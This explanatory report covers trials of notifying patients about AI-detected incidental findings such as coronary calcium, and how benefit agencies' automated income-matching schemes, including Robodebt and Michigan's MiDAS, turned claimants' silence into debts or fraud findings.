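| If you think our method is unfair, or something else is wrong, tell us in the space on the form. | Makes room for an objection |
| If we don't hear from you by Monday 25 January, we will ask your employer for your pay dates. We won't take any money while we check. Call us if you need more time. | States the deadline and a default that can't create a debt |
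| Call the income team on 555-0178, weekdays 8 to 6, and give the number 2093. We have interpreters. You can also post the form back free of charge, or use the number on our website. | Says whom to call and how to reply |
| We will write to you with our decision and our reasons. You can appeal if you disagree. | Says what comes after his reply |

A bad version of the second notice might read like this:

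> **Overpayment: action required.** Our records show a discrepancy between your declared and verified income for the relevant period. Failure to supply satisfactory evidence within 14 days of the date of this letter will lead to recovery action. Log in to your account to update your income.

The heading refers to a debt that nobody has established. The word "verified" presents the agency's guess as a fact, and because the letter never mentions the averaging, he has no way of finding the mistake. The letter also leaves out the amounts and dates, and doesn't say what evidence would be "satisfactory". If he doesn't reply, the agency goes straight to recovering the money. He can reply only online, through a form with one box for a corrected income, although his yearly income was correct all along. If he enters 13,000 again, he will seem to be agreeing with the agency.

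Nobody has tested the two model notices on readers either. Before sending thousands of letters, an agency can give a draft to a dozen people, including some who read with difficulty. It can then take the draft back and ask them what the agency found, what happens if they do nothing, and what the deadline is. Ankolekar proposes judging explanations to patients the same way, by whether patients can answer such questions afterwards. If several readers of the income letter say they owe the agency money, the first line needs rewriting.

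## Telling patients about a risk that software has found

Nobody has sent those two letters to real people, but researchers at Stanford have sent patients a message much like the first one and recorded what happened. Their trial, NOTIFY-1, is still the clearest evidence that care changes when a hospital reports what software found on an old scan. It is much less clear whether the patients' copies of the message contributed to that change or the doctors' copies caused all of it.

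### What Stanford did with its old scans

NOTIFY-1 used chest CT scans from 2014 to 2019 that doctors had ordered for reasons other than the heart. The researchers ran a deep learning program over the scans of 2,113 patients who had no known artery disease and no statin prescription on record. It flagged calcium in 424 of them, or one in five. Staff then checked the charts and excluded people for reasons that included advanced cancer, dementia, an earlier dedicated heart scan and not speaking English, which left 194. A radiologist reviewed their scans and confirmed the calcium in 173.

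If a hospital had written to patients directly from the software's output, it would have sent 424 messages, 251 of them to people the researchers eventually excluded. Some exclusions suited the study more than the patients, since a Spanish speaker with calcium needs the message as much as anyone. Others would have spared people a pointless or upsetting letter. The radiologist did not confirm the software's finding in 21 of the 194 scans, about one in nine.

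In 2021 the researchers randomly assigned 86 of the 173 patients to notification and 87 to usual care. Each notified patient's primary care clinician first got a message in the electronic health record that showed the calcium and gave the guideline advice to consider a statin. The clinicians had two weeks to object to the patient being told, and none did. The patient then got a message in the hospital's online portal with an image of the calcium from their own scan. If they didn't open it, the researchers posted a letter, and they sent one reminder.

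Six months later, 44 of the 86 notified patients had a statin prescription (51.2%), compared with 6 of the 87 others (6.9%). The groups were small, but the true difference is probably between 32 and 56 percentage points. Few messages in medicine change prescribing that much, and this one was about scans at least a year or two old, and in some cases seven years old.

The result is still a count of prescriptions at one university health system. A prescription doesn't prove that the patient takes the pills, and it is little evidence of how well the patient decided. The other 42 notified patients include people who talked it over and sensibly declined, people whose doctor never raised it, and perhaps people who never saw the message. In the prescription rate, they all count as the same failure. If the aim is to let patients decide, a hospital should count how many learned of the finding and made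 a choice, whichever way they chose.

More of the notified patients were also tested for coronary artery disease, 13 of 86 (15.1%) compared with 2 of 87 (2.3%) in the other group. Some of these tests may have found a narrowed artery in time. But doctors usually respond to calcium in a person without symptoms by lowering cholesterol, and a test can lead to further procedures that carry risks. Thirteen people are too few to show whether the extra testing did more good than harm, so a hospital that copies the programme should track that testing from the start.

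### The trials that followed

Stanford's next trial, NOTIFY-PICTURE, tested notifying people soon after a chest scan rather than years later (Dudum, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of Real-Time Notification of AI-Detected Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium*). As in NOTIFY-1, a radiologist confirmed the calcium before anyone was told about it, according to Stanford Health Care's *Picture of Incidental Calcium To Understand Risk Estimate (PICTURE) Trial*.

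The design improved on NOTIFY-1 in ways a hospital could copy. Syfrah (2022), a website that republishes US trial register entries, gives a target of 202 participants and lists Spanish, Vietnamese, Cantonese and Mandarin speakers as eligible, as well as English speakers. People with a statin allergy or muscle symptoms from statins could not take part. Two months after the notice, the team checked each patient's record for a statin prescription or a documented discussion. Only patients with neither got a second notice, which was sent to their home address and to their clinician. Patients who had talked to their doctor and declined therefore got no reminder, which seems right. The entry is inconsistent about the order of the messages. In one passage the patient is notified two weeks after the clinician, and in another both are notified at the same time.

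The main outcome was again new statin prescriptions at six months. The notified group again got both messages, so the design can't separate the effect of telling the patient from the effect of telling the clinician. It also can't show whether notices prevent heart attacks. *Coronary artery calcium score*, a review of the field, expected the trial to assess cardiovascular events over ten years, but the register lists only a ten-year risk calculated with a formula. The American College of Cardiology's *ACCEL Lite* (2026), in introducing an interview about the trial, still says more research is needed on how to turn such findings into better care.

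Another Stanford trial, NOTIFY-ASCVD, tested whether including the picture matters. Its 233 participants already had artery disease but were not taking a drug to lower cholesterol. According to Syfrah (2023), one group got a notice with an image from their own scan, another got the notice without it, and a third got usual care. Clinicians again heard two weeks before patients, and both got a second message after two months. The trial finished in March 2026, and its register entry, updated the following month, had no results. If the image makes no difference, hospitals would not need to produce one for every patient.

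The trial that would have mattered most will apparently not happen. Stanford planned to enrol 40,000 people with a lot of calcium on a lung cancer screening scan and to count deaths, heart attacks and strokes over about six years. An older copy of the register entry, *NOTIFY (New Observations Taking Information From Yesterday)* on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, lists enrolment as about to begin. The copy at Syfrah (2023), updated in February 2026, lists the trial as withdrawn, the register's term for a trial that stopped before anyone joined.

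A trial has to be about that big because a notice prevents heart attacks only indirectly, by leading some people to take a drug that prevents some of them. Suppose that 6 in every 100 people without a notice would die or have a heart attack or stroke within six years, that notices lead 40 more people in every 100 to take a statin, and that the drug prevents a quarter of these events (all three figures are invented). Notices would then prevent a tenth of the events, lowering the rate from 6 to 5.4 per 100. That is about half an event fewer among the 86 people notified in NOTIFY-1, but 120 fewer among 20,000 people (1,080 instead of 1,200), which is a large enough difference to distinguish from chance.

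A larger planned trial will measure different outcomes. UCLA's *Health Enhanced Artery Risk Tracking With Widespread Implementation and Screening Effort* describes a study across several health systems with an expected 120,000 participants, all of whom have calcium on an old scan and cholesterol that is high or hasn't been measured recently. The study will notify half of them immediately and the other half after six months. It will measure treatment, cholesterol, clinic visits, referrals and heart tests, so it should show whether notices lead to a lot of extra testing. It can't show much about heart attacks, because everyone will be notified within six months. The study had not started recruiting when UCLA posted the description.

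The closest evidence on clinical events comes from a trial that used neither AI nor old scans. In CorCal Outcomes, researchers at Intermountain Health in the western United States randomly assigned 5,772 people without known artery disease to get statin advice based on either a calcium scan or the usual risk formula. The European Society of Cardiology's *New data presented on the use of coronary artery calcium* (2026) reports that after 4.2 years, 2.7% of each group had died, had a heart attack or stroke, or needed a procedure to reopen an artery. There were too few events for the researchers to conclude that the calcium method was at least as good as the formula.

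Among people advised to take a statin because of calcium in their arteries, 62% kept taking it, compared with 23% of those advised because of a risk formula. Perhaps patients find a deposit in their own arteries more persuasive than a score calculated from age and blood pressure. But the formula led to a recommendation more than three times as often, so those advised probably included many people at lower risk who had less reason to continue. The difference in how often statins were recommended also means that about the same number of people kept taking them in both groups, with 62 continuing for every 100 advised because of calcium and 69 for every 300 advised because of the formula.

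The evidence on calcium scans and anxiety is reassuring but limited. The same review of calcium scoring describes ROBINSCA, a trial that randomised 43,447 people to heart screening by calcium scan or by traditional risk factors. Compared with the traditional method, calcium scans did not affect quality of life or cause clinically relevant anxiety. But those people had been offered a heart check. Someone who was scanned for a cough four years ago, and has not asked about her heart, might take the news differently.

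### Whether the patient's copy adds anything

AI INFORM, a trial run by researchers at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, notified clinicians, but not patients, about calcium on the patients' chest scans. Software from Nanox, which partly funded the study, measured the calcium on scans less than three years old. The 660 patients were between 40 and 75 and either took nothing for cholesterol or still had high cholesterol despite treatment. For 325 of them, the clinician got an email and an alert in the health record.

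Within six months, 42.5% of patients in the alert group had started or stepped up treatment, compared with 10.1% in the other group. After a year, the figures were 62.7% and 19.1%. LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, fell by an average of 17 mg/dL in the alert group and 4 mg/dL in the other. In an interview with Hall (2026) in *SCCT*, Ron Blankstein, a cardiologist on the team, argues that the fall shows patients are taking the drugs and not just collecting prescriptions. The alerts did not lead to more heart imaging (16.6% compared with 16.9%).

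However, nine people died in the alert group, against two in the other group (2.8% against 0.6%, P = 0.035). Taken alone, that difference is statistically significant. Only five of the eleven deaths were cardiovascular (four in the alert group and one in the other), and it is hard to see how an alert about calcium or a few months on a statin would cause the rest. The researchers also compared about a dozen outcomes, so the chance that at least one P value would fall below 0.05 by luck is nearly half. Still, eleven deaths are too few to rule out harm. AI INFORM's other centres are still collecting data, as Hall reports, and deaths there need as much attention as prescriptions.

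Telling both patients and clinicians raised prescriptions by 44 points at Stanford, and telling clinicians alone raised treatment by 32 points in Boston. The 12-point difference can't be attributed to the patient's message, because the trials differed in other ways. The Boston trial, AI INFORM, counted any cholesterol drug and any increase in dose, and it included a few people who were already on treatment. It also ran later, with newer scans and a different kind of alert. The ranges around the two results overlap too, and the Boston difference could plausibly be anything from 26 to 39 points.

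The clearest way to separate the effect of notifying patients from that of notifying clinicians is a two-by-two trial, with four groups in which nobody, only clinicians, only patients, or both get a message. None of the calcium trials described here has a patient-only group or compares notifying clinicians with notifying both. Two trials in other areas did use this design.

*Effect of Nudges to Clinicians, Patients, or Both to Increase Statin Prescribing* (Adusumalli, Kanter and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 4,131 primary care patients in Pennsylvania who qualified for a statin but didn't have one. Clinicians in some practices got a prompt during the visit to decide about a statin, and monthly feedback on how their prescribing compared with their colleagues'. Some patients got a text message a few days before their visit. Compared with usual care, prescribing rose by 5.5 percentage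 points when only clinicians got messages and by 7.2 points when both did. Text messages to patients alone raised it by 0.9 points, which could easily be chance.

In this trial, nearly all of the effect came through the clinician, and texting patients as well as prompting clinicians added perhaps 1.7 points. That makes sense, because patients can't write prescriptions. But the text only reminded patients about statins in general, and someone who learns that a hospital has found something in their own arteries has a better reason to bring it up.

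The other trial is about a harder subject, the *serious illness conversation*, in which a cancer doctor asks what matters most to a patient who may not have long to live. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer at High Mortality Risk* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) covers 4,450 patients whom a machine-learning model had picked out as likely to die soon. All their clinicians already got text reminders about them. In the trial, some clinicians also got weekly comparisons with their colleagues, and some patients got a questionnaire about their goals and wishes before the visit.

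Neither addition had an effect by itself. Together, they made conversations happen about 1.55 times as fast as the reminders alone, with a range of 1.00 to 2.40, so the effect was barely significant. This fits the idea that a patient's message helps when the clinician is also ready to respond, but one borderline result is weak evidence for it. The questionnaire asked patients for their preferences without telling them about the prediction, and left the doctor to raise the prognosis. That seems a humane way to involve someone in a decision that depends on a forecast of death.

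Some trials found no benefit from giving patients more information from a model. In the bowel cancer trial described in the previous section, adding people's own risk to a decision aid did not increase screening. PRIMA-AI, a German trial reported in 2026, tested software risk predictions in the follow-up care of 76 kidney transplant patients. Conversations took place in 39% of cases with the software and 40% without. With so few patients, the trial could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in either direction.

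Patients in these trials probably had less to learn than patients who receive a calcium notice. People who come to a clinic to discuss bowel screening are already thinking about it, and transplant patients see specialists often. In the calcium trials, the notices gave patients and clinicians a fact that had been unused in an archive and had an obvious next step. My reading would be different if the notices had given only a percentage.

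Telling the patient also has benefits that prescription rates don't measure. A year after the Boston alerts, 37% of the patients had no change in treatment. Some of them had probably discussed treatment and declined it, and others may never have heard about the calcium. If the hospital tells only the clinician, the patient's chance to decide depends on the clinician opening the alert, agreeing with it and finding time to raise it. Patients also move and change doctors, and those who know about a finding can tell their new doctor.

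### Alerts with no clinician in between

A smartwatch can notify its wearer of a possible heart problem before any doctor knows about it. *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019), the best-known study of this, followed 419,297 Apple Watch wearers in the United States. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke and often comes and goes. The watch periodically checked the wearer's pulse with a light sensor. If one reading looked irregular, it took more, and it sent a notification when five out of six were irregular.

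Half of the wearers were monitored for 117 days or more, and 2,161 people, roughly one in 200, got a notification. Of the 1,376 who answered a survey 90 days later, 57% had contacted a health care provider outside the study. That is the best figure for how many people act on such an alert, but it is probably too high for wearers in general, because people who answer surveys tend to be more conscientious. If none of those who skipped the survey had sought care, the share would be 36%.

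The researchers also offered notified people a video visit and an ECG patch to wear at home. Of the 450 who returned a patch with usable data, 34% had atrial fibrillation on it. Some of the others may have had it too, because the rhythm could have returned to normal before the patch arrived. But wearers can't tell whether their own alert was a false alarm, and the clinician who sees them has to start the diagnosis from scratch. In *Clinical evaluation and diagnostic yield following evaluation of abnormal pulse detected using Apple Watch*, Wyatt, Poole and colleagues (2020) looked at 264 Mayo Clinic patients whose records mentioned an abnormal pulse reading from the watch. Only 30 of them, about 11%, got a heart diagnosis that called for action.

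Notifying people directly, without going through a clinician, gets them the news at once and ensures that someone other than an overworked doctor has it. But the wearer then has to sort real findings from false ones, as a radiologist would, and four in ten survey respondents had not pursued the finding outside the study. A hospital can do better on both counts by checking the finding first and following up with people who don't reply.

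### Asking while the patient is still there

Clinics can ask patients about some findings right away. In a San Francisco study reported in 2026, software flagged 525 of 4,145 screening mammograms as higher risk. The researchers offered flagged women a same-day reading by a radiologist so they would not have to wait for the result, and 100 women consented.

The 19% figure (100 consents from 525 flagged women) understates the share who accepted when asked, because the study enrolled women only on certain days and many came in when nobody was there to ask them. If staff had been enrolling on one day in four (an invented figure), about 131 flagged women could have been asked, and 100 consents would mean that 76% said yes. At two days in five, also invented, 210 could have been asked and the share would be 48%. An acceptance rate should be calculated only from the people who were asked, so a hospital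 that wants to use one in its rule for when to ask needs to record every invitation as well as every consent.

### Who hears first, and who can stop the message

Stanford's order in NOTIFY-1, radiologist first, then clinician, then patient, is a sensible starting point for a finding like calcium. It gives the clinician time to look at the chart before the patient calls. No clinician objected, though the chart review had probably already removed the patients a clinician would have worried about. With only 86 patients, the true objection rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. At that rate, a programme that sends 10,000 notices would get 350 objections, so the hospital needs a rule for handling them.

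The steps below are a proposal. No trial has compared them with another arrangement.

1. A radiologist looks at every flagged scan. If there is no calcium, the case ends and nobody writes to the patient. The radiologist decides only whether the finding is real.
2. A nurse or pharmacist reads the chart and checks whether the patient already takes a statin, already knows, or is too ill for the finding to matter. They can change the message or hold it back, and they record why.
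3. The patient's clinician gets the finding, the image, a draft of the patient's message and the date on which it will go out. The clinician can phone the patient sooner, correct the draft or object.
4. If the clinician does nothing by that date, the message goes out.
5. If the clinician objects, they give a written reason, and a second clinician decides within a week whether it is good enough.
6. If the patient doesn't open the message, the hospital posts a letter. After two months somebody looks for a prescription or a recorded conversation, and phones if there is neither.

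Step 4 sets a default for when the clinician does not respond. If the message had to wait for approval, a doctor on leave could keep a patient from learning about the finding in her arteries without anyone noticing. The two weeks should therefore run from the day the hospital sends the clinician the finding, not the day the clinician opens it.

The grounds for objecting to notification should be narrow. A clinician may know that the finding is wrong for a reason the scan doesn't show, or that the patient has asked not to hear about incidental findings. A patient in a psychiatric crisis may need to hear the news later and in person, in which case the objection should include a review date. If the patient might be anxious, that is a reason to phone instead of writing. A clinician shouldn't object because the patient probably won't want a statin, since that decision belongs to the patient.

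The head start has to shrink as the danger grows. Only the two weeks in this table come from a trial.

| Finding | Clinician's head start | How the patient hears |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium in the heart arteries, no symptoms | Two weeks | Portal message, then a letter, then a call |
| Lung nodule that a radiologist thinks may be cancer | Two working days | Call from a clinician who can book the next test |
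| Possible blood clot in the lung | None | Call from whoever can reach the patient first |

In the United States, federal rules against information blocking also generally require hospitals to let patients see results in their electronic record without needless delay. A hospital can wait two weeks before sending an explanation, but once the radiologist has put the calcium in the record, it should expect some patients to read about it before their doctor calls.

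Many people have no regular doctor who can be told about the finding first. NOTIFY-PICTURE excluded patients without active primary or heart care at Stanford, and the planned UCLA and Stanford study will also require recent contact with a clinician, so these trials offer no evidence about the people most likely to miss follow-up care. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* lists streamlined care pathways, with radiology, cardiology and primary care working together, as essential to this kind of screening. Before messaging someone without a doctor, the hospital therefore has to name a clinic that will see them. The two-week wait serves no purpose for these patients because they have no doctor to wait for.

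## Asking benefit claimants before a decision takes effect

A benefit claimant who ignores a letter about his income can lose the money he lives on, because the agency has usually decided in advance what it will do if he doesn't answer. This differs from the case of a patient who ignores a message about calcium in her arteries and keeps the care she already had.

Agencies in many countries compare what a claimant declared with records from a tax office or an employer. If the two differ, they write to the claimant and ask them to confirm or dispute the outside record. They apply a set rule to claimants who don't reply by the deadline. Some laws require a hearing before an agency takes away a benefit, but agencies design most of the steps themselves.

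A safe procedure and a harmful one can have the same steps in the same order, so an auditor can't tell from a flow chart which one the agency has built.

| Step | Safe version | Harmful version |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Compares pay and declarations for the same fortnight | Spreads a yearly or quarterly total evenly |
| Message | Names both records and the assumption behind the mismatch | Asks the person to confirm a total, or whether they lied |
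| Reply | Lets staff correct the record on reasonable evidence | Leads to the same result whichever box the person ticks |
| Silence | Sends the case to someone who looks for the missing fact | Creates a debt or a finding of fraud |

Australia and Michigan both built the harmful version, and official inquiries, audits and court cases have since documented how each one worked.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator. Previously, staff who found a mismatch could use the department's legal powers to get pay records from the employer. Under Robodebt, the department left recipients to get the records themselves. It went from checking about 20,000 cases a year to sending up to 20,000 letters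 a week by late 2016.

The online system showed people the income that the tax office held for a job and asked them to confirm or update it. Someone who saw a correct yearly total would naturally confirm it, but Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. If the person confirmed the total without breaking it down, or didn't respond at all, the system spread the total evenly over the period of the job, which was often the whole year. A person who truthfully confirmed the total could therefore be given the same debt as someone who never opened the letter. The system also added a 10% recovery fee unless the person gave an acceptable excuse, which someone who never replied couldn't do.

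In the earlier overpayment example, averaging wrongly moved a man's wages into months when he had no job. Averaging can also create a debt for somebody who claimed all year and declared all their earnings on time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a benefit pays 600 a fortnight. The agency ignores the first 100 of fortnightly earnings and takes off half of anything above that, so the benefit reaches zero at earnings of 1,300. A fruit picker earns 2,500 a fortnight for six fortnights and nothing in the other 20.

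| | Real fortnights | Averaged fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 2,500 in six, zero in 20 | About 577 in all 26 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | Zero in six, 600 in 20 | About 361.50 in all 26 |
| Benefit due for the year | 12,000 | 9,400 |

The agency correctly paid her 12,000. Averaging suggests that she was due only 9,400, which produces a debt of 2,600. Her benefit falls to zero once she earns 1,300 in a fortnight, so anything she earns above that doesn't reduce it further. Averaging moves that extra money into the fortnights when she earned nothing, where it does reduce her benefit. Some other patterns of pay produce the opposite error. If she had earned 1,000 in 13 fortnights and nothing in the rest, averaging would suggest that the agency had paid her 650 too little.

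The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, found income averaging completely inconsistent with decades of Australian social security policy. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he points out that averaging suits people who earn steadily all year. Many welfare recipients don't, including students, whose academic year doesn't line up with the tax year.

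People could avoid the debt by finding old payslips, but many couldn't find them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who couldn't answer because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Markers on government files should have excluded vulnerable people from the scheme or got them more help, but the markers often lapsed and staff applied them inconsistently. Private debt collectors, who had incentives to mention the government's enforcement powers, then chased some of these people.

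By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, and tribunals repeatedly ruled against averaging. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme still continued until November 2019. That month the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that an averaged debt against one recipient, Deanna Amato, was invalid. In the preface to her report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

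### What Robodebt cost

*Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee report, lists A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them and recovered almost A$752 million. Other sources count more victims. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* gives more than 440,000, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives more than 500,000, perhaps because that count includes people who got a letter but never a debt based on averaged income.

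In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation. In 2023, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS, Holmes reported that a further compensation scheme would be too complex to set up and that the government should raise welfare payments instead. But claimants used new evidence from the inquiry to reopen their case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. Split equally among 440,000 people, that would be about A$1,080 each.

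The Independent's figures for legal and administrative costs add up to a further A$73.5 million. The government will therefore pay about A$660 million, not counting refunds and cancelled debts, because of a scheme it had promoted as a way to recover A$1.7 billion. Worse, the inquiry found that the scheme had contributed to at least three suicides.

Law reform has moved more slowly than compensation. The commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in government services, with plain-language notice of automation, a clear route to review, and business rules that independent experts can inspect. The government accepted nearly all of its recommendations, in full or in principle, in November 2023, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on such a framework a year later. In 2025 the government introduced a bill about a related practice called income apportionment.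 When the days covered by one payslip fell in two benefit fortnights, officials spread the pay evenly over those days. The bill proposed to make past uses of the practice lawful and to offer some of the people affected up to A$600.

### Michigan's questionnaires

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency went further than Robodebt, because it treated silence as proof of intent. From October 2013 to August 2015 it ran the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five claimants against the agency's contractors and officials, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed decision rules that the agency had written.

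The court's 2020 opinion describes the steps. When employers' wage reports and a claimant's declarations didn't match, MiDAS issued a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen online contact had 10 days to reply, and those who used the post had 14. If they didn't reply in time, the rules required a finding that they had knowingly misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even when the claimant indicated that she hadn't deliberately given false information. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, took tax refunds and garnished wages. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many didn't learn of the finding until after the deadline.

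MiDAS looked back over six years of claims, so it sent questions to people who had long since stopped claiming. According to a 2019 appeal ruling on vLex, the complaint alleged that many no longer had any reason to open their online accounts, and that the agency made no other attempt to reach them. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. The questionnaire reached her account in May 2014, with a generic email telling her to check it. A year later, the agency charged her $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

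The agency often had evidence that people weren't getting its letters. Several letters it sent to Kristen Mendyk came back as undeliverable while it took almost $6,000 from her wages and tax refunds. Michelle Davison phoned in December 2014 to give a new address. Two weeks later the agency sent a fraud finding to that address without ever resending the questionnaire there. She won a late appeal in 2017.

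Two of the five, Mendyk and Khadija Cole, signed settlements admitting fraud during their bankruptcies. Mendyk also accepted that she had reported her wages wrongly, though she said it was a mistake. But Cole's file shows how little the agency knew about her earnings when it accused her. It recorded her as earning exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. Hardly any hourly worker earns the same amount to the cent for three months, and she alleges that the agency had divided a longer period's wages by the number of weeks. Michigan called this income spreading, and Robodebt used the same kind of averaging on a larger scale.

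The wording of the questionnaire made a useful reply less likely. CSG, a consulting firm, had advised the agency to mention fraud in the title, explain what the employer had reported, give the amount at stake and make clear that the form wasn't voluntary. The agency's new form did none of this. An earlier ruling in the case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan quotes a yes-or-no question about whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information. A person who had made an honest mistake could tell from this question that the agency was suspicious, but not which week or employer it was asking about.

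CSG's other advice was worse. It recommended spreading earnings evenly when the employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures, and it wanted the form to give people fewer ways to clear themselves, such as a question about mistakes. It did say an examiner should review the system's recommendations. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the system, which would have made it easier for a tired examiner to let an accusation stand.

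### What the reviews found

Michigan later reviewed its fraud findings in stages. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the best-known figure, a 93% error rate in the first stage. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts behind that rate, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final totals.

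| Review | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2016: decided by computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| August 2017: decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017: started by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Across the two final groups, the agency reversed about 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It was refunding more than $20.8 million. These percentages cover only the accusation of fraud. In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but hadn't meant to deceive anyone.

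The cases that went to an investigator had half the error rate of the rest. The agency's choice of which cases to refer may explain some of that gap, and a 44% error rate is still terrible for a human check. Staff could make fraud findings by working through the same decision rules as the software, so they reached the same finding when a questionnaire went unanswered. In some cases, people were also less involved than they appeared to be. A state witness testified that an examiner had decided Mendyk's case, but the file showed that an automatic process had moved it through its last stages within seconds, late in the evening.

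The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's spring 2017 progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, covers 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. In another 15%, staff reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% the agency had the claimant's answer on file but had received it after the decision. For the last two groups, about 1,500 people, reaching the claimant once or reading late replies would have been enough to prevent or correct the error.

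Silence was also much weaker evidence of fraud than the agency's rule implied. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of every 1,000 people flagged have committed fraud, and 70 of those 100 don't reply. Of the 900 honest people, 540 don't reply either, because the question went to an account they no longer open. Of the 610 people who don't reply, 70, or about 11%, have committed fraud, compared with 10% of everyone flagged.

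State and federal officials objected while people were still dealing with the consequences. The state auditor reported in April 2016 that the agency needed to explain its accusations better and gather more information before making them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The US Department of Labor had already told the agency that it couldn't let an automated system decide that someone had committed fraud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later found that the agency's forms hadn't adequately described the accusations. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on a mismatch found by a computer.

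A separate class action, *Bauserman*, ended in a $20 million settlement, which a judge approved in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). People had to file claims to get their share, and MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that 3,206 of the 8,205 eligible people (39%) did. The lack of claims from the other 61% doesn't show that they thought they were owed nothing.

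Michigan was back in court over pandemic-era overpayments. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025) describes a $55 million settlement affecting more than 23,000 workers, along with changes that include plainer instructions. The judge also let the agency resume collecting certain overpayments.

### Medicaid renewals and silence at scale

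Claimants who don't reply can lose benefits in routine eligibility checks as well as in fraud detection. During the pandemic, Congress paid US states extra on condition that they didn't remove people from Medicaid. When that condition ended in spring 2023, the states had to recheck everyone's eligibility. Under federal rules, a state must first try to renew a person's coverage from data it can already get. If that doesn't work, the state sends a form, pre-filled for most people, and allows at least 30 days for a reply. People who don't return the form lose coverage.

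By September 2024 more than 25 million people had lost Medicaid coverage, according to the tracker kept by KFF, a health policy research organisation. In 69% of cases the state ended coverage for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form, without establishing that the person no longer qualified. The share ranged from under a quarter in Maine to over 90% in Nevada. Most of this difference must come from how the states ran their renewals and which people they had to ask, because people's ability to fill in forms can't vary that much between states.

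Some of those who stayed silent had found a job with insurance and had no reason to write back. Others still needed Medicaid. In early 2024, KFF surveyed 1,227 adults who had been on Medicaid before the rechecks began, and 19% had lost it at some point. Of that group, 47% were back on Medicaid by the time of the survey, 28% had other insurance and 23% had none. Seven in ten had gone without insurance for a time. These figures come from only about 230 people's accounts of their own histories, and some who re-enrolled may have become eligible again in the meantime. Even so, nearly half were back within a year, so many of the terminations probably saved little money and interrupted people's care.

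Automatic renewal can go wrong too. In September 2023 the federal government announced that 30 states had been checking eligibility for whole households at once. Children usually qualify at higher incomes than their parents do, so a state could have renewed a child from its own data, but instead it asked the family for a form and removed the child when the form didn't come back. About half a million people, many of them children, were due to get their coverage back.

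In 2018 Arkansas began requiring some adults on Medicaid to report 80 hours a month of work or similar activity, at first only through a website, and about 18,000 people lost coverage within months. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019 that more than 95% of the people targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. A third of those subject to the rule had heard nothing about it. The 2025 federal budget law requires most states to introduce work requirements by January 2027 and to recheck many adults' eligibility every six months instead of every year. It also requires states to use data they already have where possible, and gives people 30 days to respond before they lose coverage. The number of eligible people who lose it will depend heavily on how well each state uses that data.

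### Pre-filled forms

France has tried to remove most of the work of reporting income. Since 1 March 2025, after a trial in five departments, people who claim its minimum income benefit or its top-up for low-paid workers have received a quarterly declaration with wages and most benefits already filled in. The figures come from monthly reports that employers and public bodies send to the state. The claimant checks them, corrects any errors and submits the form. Previously, claimants had to work out which amount to copy from each payslip, and many of their errors were honest mistakes that later led to debts.

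Robodebt also showed people a figure and asked them to confirm it, so pre-filling alone does not guarantee a correct payment. The French figure is much safer to confirm because it covers the months that determine the payment, while Robodebt used a yearly figure in a fortnightly calculation. Australia's welfare agency has since moved towards the French approach and now pre-fills claimants' income reports with payroll data.

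Even data that is updated often can be misleading. Britain's Universal Credit uses monthly pay reports from employers, and when some claimants' payday fell just before a weekend or bank holiday, the system counted two months' wages in one month and none in the next. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the government had acted irrationally by making no adjustment for these claimants. Claimants also tend to accept the figures shown on an official form, so an agency should check a sample of confirmed forms for uncorrected errors.

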